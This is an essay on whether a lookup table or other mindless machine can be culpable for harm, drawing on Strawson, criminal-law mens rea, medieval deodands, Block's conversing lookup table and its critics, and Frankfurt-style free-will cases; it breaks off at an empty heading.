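# Can a lookup table be to blame? Culpability and machines that do harm without understanding

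## Causing harm and being to blame for it

Culpability, or blameworthiness, means being properly open to blame for a wrong. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly studied it in ordinary adults. A machine that does harm without understanding anything is a harder case. The simplest such machine is a lookup table, which stores a fixed output for every possible input and answers only by retrieving it. It need not look simple from the outside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one large enough to carry on an hour's conversation. Whether such a machine could be culpable depends partly on what it is and partly on what blame is. It is better to start with blame, because people use the word for several different things without distinguishing them.

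Suppose a man is killed in one of three ways. A rock comes loose from a cliff and falls on him, a nurse at the end of a long shift misreads his chart and gives him ten times the right dose of a drug, or a nephew who wants the man's house stirs the same drug into his tea. The rock, the nurse and the nephew are each causally responsible, because each brought about the death. But the nephew is very culpable, the nurse somewhat, and the rock not at all. Liability, a legal duty to pay or to undergo a sanction, is distinct from both causal responsibility and culpability. The hospital may owe the man's widow damages for the nurse's mistake even if its directors did nothing wrong.

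People, too, can cause harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion even if she is not to blame for it.

### Three conditions

Most theories of moral responsibility share three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome, must have known or been able to consider what might follow from her act, and must have been free to act otherwise. If a patient dies of an overdose, the causal condition clears a nurse on the next ward, who may be just as careless as the one who gave it but did not contribute to the death. The knowledge condition clears a nurse who measures out the correct dose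 from a vial that the factory mislabelled. The freedom condition clears, or nearly clears, a nurse who gives the overdose at gunpoint, because she had no real choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* names two core conditions, control and knowledge. One can count the conditions differently, but the number matters less than how strictly one reads the knowledge condition. The nurse who misread the chart didn't know what she was doing either, so if ignorance always excused people, she would be excused along with the nurse who had the mislabelled vial. The usual answer is that the nurse who misread the chart could and should have known.

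That repair needs some defending. The same entry discusses a case from the philosophers Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, in which a man promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and goes straight past the shop. He seems to owe an apology, yet he never decided to break his promise, and it sounds odd to say that he controlled his forgetting. Murray and Vargas reply, roughly, that he did have the relevant kind of control, because the processes that steer a person's attention normally adjust to what the person has reason to care about, even though they failed to this time. If they are right, careless people are to blame because they have a capacity that a rock lacks and failed to use it well.

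Real cases are less clear than Randy's. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three of them. One of its operators testified that she had got used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. It is hard to say whether she should have known, given that experience had taught her to ignore its messages.

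### Excused or exempt

The rock fails the knowledge condition and the freedom condition, but nobody would say that it has a good excuse. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) offers a way to see why, starting from how people feel when others injure them. If someone treads on another person's hand, it may hurt just as much whether it was an accident or an act of contempt, but the resentment will be quite different, because people resent the ill will or indifference behind an injury.

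Strawson then distinguishes two kinds of plea that make resentment subside. "He didn't mean to", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative" show that this injury involved no lack of regard, but the agent is still someone from whom others may demand decent regard. "He's only a child" and the plea that he is deeply deranged instead show that the agent himself is not an appropriate target of resentment. Philosophers, following Gary Watson, now say that the pushed man has an excuse and the child an exemption. Some exemptions are temporary. Strawson mentions a man acting under post-hypnotic suggestion, who will be open to resentment again once the suggestion wears off.

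People take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards an exempt person. They see someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. People can fight or negotiate with such a person, but they can't quarrel or reason with him. Strawson adds that people can also see normal adults this way, as a matter of policy or as a rest from the strain of involvement, though not for long. So taking this attitude towards people doesn't show that they are exempt. For example, a hospital manager who studies nurses' error rates is managing them in this sense, but they can still be to blame for their errors.

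Resentment is also related to other reactions. The widow resents what the nurse did, a stranger who reads about it is indignant, and the nurse herself feels guilty. Strawson thinks that these reactions have common roots, and that we can barely imagine a person who had one kind without any trace of the others. He is writing about human beings, and the people he exempts are those whom immaturity or illness keeps out of ordinary relationships. Calling a machine exempt extends his idea. The extension seems fair, although one difference is that a child usually grows out of the exemption.

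Blame can mean more than one thing, even for someone who is not exempt. In a 1996 article, "Two Faces of Responsibility", Watson separated attributability from accountability. As Neil Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable for it if others can fairly sanction her for it. Suppose the nephew's family taught him from early childhood that an old man is worth what he leaves in his will. When he poisons the tea, his act expresses that outlook. Whether it is fair to punish him for flouting a standard he had almost no chance to learn is a separate question, and Watson thought that such a history might reduce accountability without removing attributability.

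T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, whom others group together as "attributionists", reject the extra step. They hold that an agent can be held to account for an act that reflects its own judgements, even if it could not have recognised the act as wrong. This looks like the most promising theory for anyone who wants to blame a machine, since it requires the least. But the machine would still need a judgement, or something like a moral outlook, for the act to reflect.

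### Guilty minds

Criminal law turns such distinctions into tests that a jury can apply. Most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind, as well as the forbidden act. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes, first requires a voluntary act or a failure to act, which rules out convulsions and movements during sleep. It then grades the defendant's state of mind.

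A person acts purposely if the result is his "conscious object", as the uncle's death is for the nephew. He acts knowingly if he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. If the nephew poisons the whole pot to kill his uncle, knowing that the housekeeper always takes a cup, he kills her knowingly. A person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A nurse is reckless if she sees that the decimal point on the chart is smudged, realises that the dose might be ten times too high and gives it anyway. A person is negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not, and his failure is a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would take. The nurse who simply misread the chart is at most negligent, and a tired slip may not be a gross enough deviation to count even as negligence.

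In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States*, a case about which crimes count as violent felonies, Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion listed the four grades from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness, and negligence. According to the American Law Institute (2021), she ranked recklessness and negligence lower because they involve too little concern about a risk. Under the Model Penal Code, if a statute does not specify a state of mind, the prosecution must show at least recklessness.

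Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require something to be going on in the defendant's mind at the time. Negligence doesn't, but it is still hard to apply to a mindless thing, because the Code compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same situation. That comparison makes little sense if the defendant was unable to notice the risk, as with a faulty thermometer that misses a fever.

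Strict liability drops the requirement of fault altogether. *The Psychology and the Mens Rea* (Creim and Burrow, 2025) places it on the same ladder, as a fifth rung below negligence. The Code treats it as an exception to the ladder, waiving the culpability requirements for petty offences and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended strict liability. The Code's arrangement seems clearer, because the court doesn't assess fault at all in these cases. Under product liability law, a court can make the manufacturer of a defective product pay on this basis without deciding whether anyone was to blame.

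### Statues and manure heaps

People have nevertheless taken legal action against things that plainly have no mind. One was a bronze statue of Theagenes, a champion athlete from the Greek island of Thasos. According to Pausanias, in *Description of Greece* (1918 translation), an enemy of Theagenes flogged the statue every night after the athlete's death, until it fell on him and killed him. The enemy's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians dropped it into the sea. They were following the Athenian lawgiver Draco, who had prescribed banishment even for lifeless things that fall and kill a man.

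Pausanias wrote some six centuries after Theagenes competed, and the story has the shape of a legend, so it is better evidence that Greeks could make sense of such a trial than that one took place on Thasos. The murder charge sounds like an accusation of guilt, but banishment need not imply guilt, since it removes a killer from the place equally well whether the killer is a man or a bronze statue. The flogging doesn't show anyone blaming a statue either. In Pausanias's account, the enemy whips the bronze as though it were Theagenes himself, so his anger is directed at a man.

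The English deodand is much better documented. When an animal or object caused an accidental death in medieval England, it or its value went to the king. The name comes from *deo dandum*, "to be given to God", as *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England* explains. Coroners' juries decided what counted as a deodand and what it was worth, often leniently. Legal History Miscellany's *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (2020) recounts a 1378 inquest into the death of Thomas Ballard, a shipman who stood on a manure heap at Billingsgate wharf to untie a boat. The heap collapsed and he drowned in the Thames. The jurors found that the boat had not moved, so the fault lay with the bottom of the manure heap, which had no value worth confiscating. Jurors are unlikely to have looked for the cheapest object if they believed they were identifying a guilty party.

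Hansard records a speech in the House of Lords in February 1845 that traced the deodand to a religious belief that the instrument of a death was accursed. The money, it said, had once been meant for masses for the dead person's soul, and a church bell that fell and killed someone was no deodand because it was consecrated. The speaker was a politician who found the law absurd in a Protestant country, so his history deserves some caution. Even if he was right, calling an object accursed does not attribute a state of mind to it. Parliament ended the practice from 1 September 1846. The text of the Act, which survives as Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, describes the forfeiture of a chattel for "having moved to or caused the death of man", which ties the forfeiture to causal responsibility.

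So these practices probably did not ascribe guilt, at least not in the sense that fits the nephew. They removed a dangerous or polluted thing, or they raised money. Some doubt remains because, on one reading of Strawson, to be responsible is just to be a target of a community's practice of blame, so a community that sincerely resented statues would make statues responsible. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on responsibility, that this would put any group's practice beyond criticism. R. Jay Wallace's version mostly avoids this problem. He agrees that facts about responsibility depend on human practices, but he thinks that a commitment to fairness organises those practices, and fairness gives people grounds to say that some targets are wrong. If so, putting a defendant on trial is not enough to make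 it culpable.

In a fourth version of the case, the hospital has replaced the nurse's judgement with a small table. Staff enter three yes-or-no facts about the patient, and each of the eight possible combinations has a row that gives a dose. The man's facts lead to the one row whose dose is lethal. The table helped cause his death, as the rock did, and the hospital may well be liable, but neither point settles whether the table, which only retrieves answers, is itself excused, exempt or to blame. If we excuse it, we treat it as something that can answer for its conduct but is cleared this time by ignorance or compulsion. If we exempt it, we hold that nothing it does could ever count against it, and that we can only repair it or switch it off. To blame it, we would have to show that it meets the conditions that the careless nurse meets.

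## The lookup table that converses like a person

The hospital's dispensing table fits on a card. Suppose the three facts are whether the patient is over 70, whether he weighs less than 50 kilograms and whether he has kidney disease. A pharmacist worked out each dose by starting at 10 milligrams and subtracting 2 for age, 3 for low weight and 4 for kidney disease. When she copied her results onto the card, she wrote 40 in one row instead of 4.

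| Over 70? | Under 50 kg? | Kidney disease? | Dose (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 10 |
| No | No | Yes | 6 |
| No | Yes | No | 7 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 8 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The man who died was over 70, of normal weight, and had kidney disease. A nurse using the card finds the row that matches his three answers and reads the number at the end. She doesn't have to subtract anything or know what a kidney is. If someone renamed the columns A, B and C and wrote 1 for yes and 0 for no, the card would work just as well, and 101 would still lead to 40. A box with three switches and a display could replace the nurse. Neither the card nor the box compares doses, so both give 40 even though it is far out of line with the other seven.

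Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows on the card, so ten facts need 1,024 rows and thirty need more than a billion. The card also has no memory. If the right dose for one patient depended on the facts about the previous patient, the pharmacist would have to write a row for every combination of the two patients' facts, 64 in all. A table can imitate memory in this way if each row lists everything that has happened so far, which is how Ned Block's machine holds a conversation.

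### Building Block's machine

Block was attacking a view of intelligence that grew out of the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One problem with the test is that judges can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to his program ELIZA, which mostly picked out keywords and returned stock replies.

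So Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), first improves the view by removing the judge. In the improved version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Block speaks of a capacity so that a paralysed person, or a clever one who pretends to be stupid, still counts as intelligent. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence.

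Block calls a sequence of sentences a typable string if a typist could type it in an hour. There are finitely many typable strings, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and a typist can press only so many in an hour. Most are gibberish, but a small fraction read as a conversation in which every second sentence is a reasonable thing to say at that point. Block calls these sensible strings. He interprets "reasonable" broadly, so the second sentence can be nonsense if the first asks for it.

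A large and clever team now writes down all the sensible strings. To keep the replies consistent, its members might give them the personality of one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine then only has to search. When the judge types a sentence, A, it finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the strings that begin A, B, C, picks one at random and types the fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

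Because each search covers the whole conversation so far, the machine can seem to remember things. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) gives the example of a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The machine never records anyone's name. When the judge asks, it types "Pradeep" because the team wrote that name into the strings that open this way. The table has another, equally large set of strings for a judge called Michio.

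Block also describes a tidier version in the form of a tree. For each sentence the judge might open with, the team writes one reply. Below that reply they list everything the judge might type next, again with one reply to each, and so on down. Conversations that start the same way share a stem. In this version the judge's sentences determine the machine's, so, as McDermott points out, the entries needn't include what the machine has typed. The table then has the same form as the dispensing card, with everything the judge has typed so far on the left and the next reply on the right. McDermott adds that each reply also needs stored typing times, because a judge would notice if Aunt Bertha divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as she added 347 and 702.

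The basic idea is older than Block's paper. McDermott traces it to a casual remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956. McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, held that a definition of machine thinking must consider how a machine arrives at its responses.

### The intelligence of a toaster

Block's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, then anything with this capacity is intelligent.
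2. A machine that only searches a list of sensible strings is logically possible, and it would have the capacity.
3. That machine would not be intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just this capacity, and whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside whoever or whatever produces it.

Block calls the view that inner processing matters in this way psychologism. It allows for intelligent beings that don't work like humans. He imagines Martians who trade with people and make films that people enjoy, but whose psychology works quite differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out one way of producing sensible replies and leaves many others open, presumably including some that engineers could build.

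The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the machine is not intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. For example, if it types a clever pun, the programmers may remark that their colleague Jones thought of it.

Block supports the verdict with several comparisons, including one to a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies if there is a sensible person at the other end, and nobody credits the radio with them. But that person has to hear the question before the radio can reply, whereas nothing the judge types into Block's machine reaches its programmers, who might all have died years earlier. The machine itself therefore has the capacity to reply, which the radio lacks, so only the machine works as a counterexample.

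In another comparison, a man plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. He copies each of the first grandmaster's moves onto the second board, then copies the second grandmaster's reply back onto the first. His play looks brilliant, although he got the method from a comic book. Block uses this example to answer the complaint that he is redefining "intelligent". People already withdraw credit for a performance when they find out it only echoes somebody else's intelligence.

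Or suppose someone who knows only English memorises a great many replies in Chinese. He may hold an intelligent conversation, but the intelligence in it isn't his. (John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese symbols that he can't read, is a close relative.)

These people are slightly awkward comparisons, because they obviously have minds. It takes some thought to see that copying moves will fool two grandmasters. Block concedes something like this in a footnote about a man with a photographic memory who recites lines by brilliant philosophers. If the man wants to seem clever and believes that memorising will do it, he has at least some thought and reason. So the comparisons show that we can credit the wrong party for a performance, but not that the party we credit has no mind.

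In another footnote, Block says that the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary kind, not because it echoes its authors. It would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident and had no authors. Block thinks intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing. He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but he thinks he doesn't have to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better definition to offer.

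That seems right if his machine is as clear a case as a paper clip. The dispensing card surely is, but it is harder to be confident about a table too large for anyone to picture.

### Too large for the universe

Block roughly estimated the table's size. He took a figure of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, guessed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour of conversation, which gives 10^1500 strings.

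McDermott counts more carefully, assuming the judge may type up to 500 characters at a time, using the 94 visible characters and the space. That allows about 7.3 × 10^988 full-length messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so he limits the judge to the 10,000 most common words, plus a small allowance for made-up words and punctuation. This leaves about 3.3 × 10^367 permitted inputs at a single node of the tree, meaning one point where it is the judge's turn to type.

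The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is about 10^-35 metres). Even if each cubic Planck length could hold a whole reply, the replies for that one node would fill some 10^182 universes. For a conversation of fifty exchanges, McDermott estimates that the tree would have about 10^17,500 nodes. Multiplying out his figures gives about 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

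Another computer scientist, Stuart Shieber (2014), worked out how long the largest physically possible table could keep up a conversation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, or nearly 17 bits a second. Each extra second of conversation therefore multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. A table that filled the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, would run out after about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times as old and correspondingly larger, the table would last only 0.6 seconds longer. The limit falls to about 27 seconds if signals must cross the table in time for the reply. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic terabit of storage in each cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

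Block can accept all of this. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. If someone defines a bachelor as a man who lives alone, it is a good objection that a married man could live alone, even if none does. Block also speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the whole table could fit inside a human head, but his argument would be no stronger if this were true.

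But some people who use conversation as a test of intelligence don't mean it as a definition. McDermott cites Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who read Turing as claiming only that a machine that does well in the test in the actual world thinks, so a machine that can't exist in the actual world isn't a counterexample. Shieber accepts that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, since intelligence may require something more than the behaviour, but he argues that the test can reveal whether a machine has it.

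Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence could account for size by requiring the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answered, it seems correctly, that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine.

If a real machine talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up, it isn't searching a complete list of conversations, but it might still be mindless in some other way. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of trees with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to match real people, who get bored, misread things and ramble. McDermott replies that nobody has found a set of tricks that greatly reduces a number like 10^17,500. Such a program would need to handle grammar, knowledge and changes of topic, and building it would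 be research in artificial intelligence. Language models now hold long conversations without a complete list, but whether they count as bags of tricks depends on how they work.

### Could the table have a mind after all?

Block denies that every machine merely passes on its designers' intelligence, even though people design every machine. He argues that if engineers ever build an intelligent machine, they will probably give it general ways of learning and solving problems. Its intelligence will then be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents did much to produce it. In the string-searching machine, by contrast, someone has already thought of each particular reply. McDermott similarly points out that a program that plays a game better than its programmer may find a forced win the programmer could never have seen.

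This is a good reply, but while we can use Block's distinction to identify who came up with an answer, it doesn't explain what else a machine needs in order to think. Suppose the hospital swaps the card for a pocket calculator that starts at 10 and subtracts. The calculator works out each dose instead of repeating someone else's answer, but it has no more of a mind than the card had.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, the example supports some version of behaviourism, the view that to have a mind is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. He endorses Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

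One possible flaw in the machine's behaviour is that it could not correctly answer "What is the time?", because its programmers fixed the replies in advance. Ben-Yami's *A note on the Chinese room* (1993) had already raised this difficulty for the man in Searle's room, since any real speaker of Chinese can answer the question. Block's machine also could not discuss this week's news. Block says that the programmers could imitate a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years, and a castaway might not know the time either.

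Ben-Yami's objection looks weakest against Block's bigger machine, which controls a robot. The robot's eyes could work like a newspaper photograph, with a limited number of dots that are each black or white. It could then see only finitely many things in a given period, so a table could pair every possible sequence of them with a movement or a sentence. That robot could look at the clock on the wall and tell the time. Someone might still fault how it uses words because of where the words come from, but that would bring the objection close to Block's own view that it matters how a machine produces its behaviour.

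McDermott challenges the verdict. He starts with a working assumption of much cognitive science, that a computer program could model a human mind, leaving conscious experience aside. Suppose someone has such a model of Aunt Bertha, and that it has beliefs and intentions if she does. A compiler, a program that rewrites other programs, then changes the model in stages without altering anything it types.

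1. The original program runs in a loop. It reads a message, works out a reply from its store of beliefs, updates the beliefs and starts again. The compiler adds a record of the time left, so that the loop has to end within the hour.
2. It replaces the instruction to react to the message with a separate branch for each of the 10^367 or so messages that the judge might type.
3. Within any one branch, both the message and the beliefs are now known. The compiler can therefore work out the reply in advance and leave only an instruction to print it. If the program needs a random number, the compiler draws it now.
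4. Each branch ends by starting the loop again with updated beliefs and less time. The compiler treats every new loop in the same way, until no branch has any time left.
5. It flattens the nested branches into one long list. Each entry says, in effect, that if the judge has typed these messages in this order, the machine should print this reply.

The list is Block's table. The store of beliefs is gone because the compiler has already worked out every effect the beliefs could have had on the conversation. The dispensing card was made in the same way on a small scale. The pharmacist's rule was the program, and the card's eight rows list its results, so the card does no subtracting.

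Compilers routinely do milder versions of this to make programs run faster. McDermott finds no plausible stage at which the intelligent program would stop being intelligent, since its abilities never change. He concludes that if the model has mental states, the table does too, and that we therefore can't dismiss the possibility that a table is intelligent.

The argument also gives McDermott a different account of where the table could come from, a question the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised too. McDermott rules out Block's team of writers as the source, because their table would only transmit the writers' mental states after a delay.

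There are at least three objections to his argument. One is that "the mind is still there at the end" doesn't follow from "there is no particular stage at which the mind disappears", because an argument of the same form leads to the opposite conclusion. The dispensing card has no mind, and we could add rows to it one at a time until it is as large as Block's machine. It is hard to believe that any single extra row could create a mind, so by this reasoning the finished table has none. The two arguments can't both be right, so the lack of a sharp line doesn't support either conclusion.

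The third stage has a more serious problem. The compiler has to work out what Aunt Bertha, with given beliefs, would say to a given message, and it is difficult to see how it could do that without running the model or something equivalent. If running the model is thinking, then the transformations are not mindless, as McDermott says they are. The thinking happens during compilation, once for every conversation she might have had, and the finished table records the results. McDermott rejects a table that records the thoughts of a team of writers, however long the delay before anyone plays it back, so he needs to explain why recording Aunt Bertha's thoughts is any better. He could say that in her case the recording and the thinker are the same person, but we don't usually think that a recording of a person is a person.

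The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whom McDermott quotes, make a related point about causation. When people think, their beliefs at one moment help cause their beliefs at the next. In the table, the entry for the judge's tenth message was there from the start, and nothing that happened at the ninth helped to produce it. McDermott answers that the table differs from an ordinary program here in detail but not in kind. This is probably the main disagreement between him and Block. The compiler has removed something essential if a mind requires earlier thoughts to cause later ones, but not if a mind requires only the right output for each history of inputs.

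McDermott is more convincing on a narrower point. Any computer that runs for only an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so one can draw everything it might do as a tree like Block's, whether its program is intelligent or stupid. Such a tree can't show that a machine lacks intelligence, because it doesn't show how the machine gets from one node to the next. McDermott means this as a criticism of Block, but it fits rather well with Block's claim that the inner process is what counts.

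Block's verdict on a machine that only searches a list still looks more plausible than McDermott's alternative, but it won't be proven until someone can say what richness of processing consists of.

### What a confession would prove

Suppose the hospital connects its dispensing card to Block's machine, so that people can ask questions about the doses. After the man's death, his widow asks the machine whether it knew that 40 milligrams would kill him. It types that it should have checked the chart again, and that it will never forgive itself. The people who wrote its replies chose these words because a decent nurse might say them. If they had modelled the replies on the murderous nephew, the machine might have typed that it had wanted the old man dead. If Block is right, the machine feels no remorse or malice, whichever answer it types.

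A jury infers a human defendant's purpose, knowledge or recklessness largely from what he did and said. This is usually safe, because jurors can assume that a man who talks like this has thoughts, and need only work out which ones. They can't assume the same of a machine, and its behaviour alone, even long conversation and apparent remorse, can't prove that it has the kind of mind that culpability requires.

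The machine's behaviour can still be evidence. By Shieber's figures, a minute of unrestricted conversation is enough to rule out a plain lookup table, but that doesn't show that the machine can think, let alone that it knew what an overdose does to a person. If McDermott is right, though, even a lookup table might have known, so if the widow's lawyer opened the machine up and found only rows, that wouldn't show it was exempt from blame.

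## Whether being deterministic excuses the table

One argument for clearing the dispensing table of blame is that it is deterministic, meaning that its state and input together allow only one next action. This argument doesn't depend on whether the table has a mind.

1. Once the nurse had entered the man's three answers, the table could not have given any dose except 40 milligrams.
2. Nothing is to blame for what it did if it could not have done otherwise.
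3. So the table is not to blame for the overdose.

The second premise is a version of the principle of alternative possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this principle with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" and "I couldn't help it". The principle also seems to explain why the nurse who is forced at gunpoint to give an overdose is not to blame.

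But people may be deterministic too. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the classic argument that determinism rules out free will. If determinism is true, causes necessitate every human action, so nobody could ever have acted otherwise, and free will requires the ability to act otherwise. If determinism is true and blame requires free will, then the nephew who poisoned the tea is no more to blame than the table.

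Hard determinists accept this conclusion. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) agree that determinism would rule out free will, but they deny that determinism is true. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even in a deterministic world. They usually argue either that a determined person could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, or that free will doesn't require that ability. List (2025) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists. So determinism alone can't excuse the table without also excusing the nephew, unless human decisions aren't determined.

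### A table that picks at random

The string-searching version of Block's machine picks at random among the stored conversations that fit, and the dispensing table could work in a similar way. Suppose the pharmacist left both 4 and 40 in the fatal row, and a box chooses between them by checking whether a radioactive atom has decayed in the last minute. An ordinary computer wouldn't do here, because it usually gets its random numbers from a deterministic calculation. The box gives 40 and the man dies. If the decay is truly random, the box could have given 4 even with everything up to that moment the same. The first premise is therefore false of this box, but the box seems no more culpable than the card.

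Whatever excuses the random box also applies to the ordinary card, so the card would be excused even if determinism excused nobody. This doesn't prove that determinism is never an excuse, because a defendant can have two good defences, and determinism might be the card's second. Most libertarians can accept the example, since they want the agent to control which way an open choice goes, and the box has no control over the atom.

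### Black and Jones

Frankfurt (1969) attacked the second premise in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. He considers a man, Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his original decision. The threat doesn't seem to make him any less responsible.

Jones could arguably still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and watches him closely. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will step in and force the decision, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones then decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be odd to excuse him on that ground, since he would have done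 the same if Black had not been there.

Frankfurt argues that a circumstance can make an act unavoidable without being part of why the person did it. When we accept "I had no choice" as an excuse, we assume the speaker is telling us why he acted. Frankfurt therefore proposes the narrower principle that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

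According to *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), David Widerker and Robert Kane are among those who think Frankfurt's example is flawed. The usual objection concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism at the point in dispute, and an incompatibilist won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided the other way.

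Frankfurt had suggested a sign of this kind, a twitch that always crosses Jones's face before he chooses one of the options. He thought the twitch could be causally related to the decision without being determined by earlier events. Another way to avoid the problem is to remove the prediction. Suppose that a process already running in Jones's brain will produce the decision at noon unless his own deliberation produces the same decision at that moment. Philosophers still dispute whether any such example fully works, but Frankfurt seems right that a threat does little to excuse Jones if it was never used.

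Even so, his principle doesn't support blaming the table. Jones's own reasons would still explain what he did if Black were absent, but without the fixed link between the card's row and its number, nothing would lead the card to give 40. The card seems to have given that dose only because it could not do otherwise. This excuse doesn't apply to the random box, but none is needed, because the box had no reasons of its own either.

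### Alternatives in a deterministic system

Other compatibilists agree that a free agent needs alternatives, but argue that determinism does not remove them. List defines free will by three conditions: the agent can pursue goals based on beliefs and desires, it has more than one course of action open to it, and such mental states make the difference to what it does.

Determinism may prevent an agent from meeting the requirement of having more than one possible course of action. List answers that what is possible depends on how finely we describe a system. If we fix the state of every neuron in a nurse's brain, perhaps only one choice of dose is possible. If we fix only what a psychologist would mention, such as that she is tired, wants to help the patient and has the chart in front of her, she might give the right dose or the wrong one. List thinks the coarser description is the relevant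 one because free will belongs to agents, not to their parts.

This would be too generous if it gave free will to anything we could describe as choosing. List considers a chess computer that picks whichever move scores highest. We could say that it wants to win and chooses among the legal moves, or we could describe it as a function that maps each position to one next position. Since the second description works just as well, he doesn't attribute free will to the chess computer, and he treats a thermostat the same way. By this standard the dispensing card clearly doesn't have free will, because its eight rows list everything it will do.

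Block's machine is a harder case because, although a list of rows describes it completely, nobody could use a list of that size. The judge would predict its replies far better by thinking of it as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and moods. List allows that we may have grounds for treating a system as a free agent if it is so complex that we can't practically explain it in any other way. His test could therefore support treating a machine that only retrieves replies as a free agent. He can avoid this conclusion because he treats the usefulness of such explanations as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, and someone who has opened the machine and seen the rows has evidence against its agency.

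Even if Block's machine passed, List still would not conclude that it could be to blame, because he separates free will from moral responsibility. Free will, in his sense, helps to describe and explain behaviour. Responsibility is a normative matter and also requires moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral cognition. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack this capacity.

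*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It distinguishes functional autonomy from strong free will, which requires a system to be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. According to the critique, that takes consciousness and emotions like those Strawson described, and moral responsibility is a further level above strong free will. List would presumably reply that this builds too much into free will, since he prefers to define it without assuming that free agents are conscious. On either view, the dispensing card falls far short of the conditions for blame.

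### Changing the kidney answer

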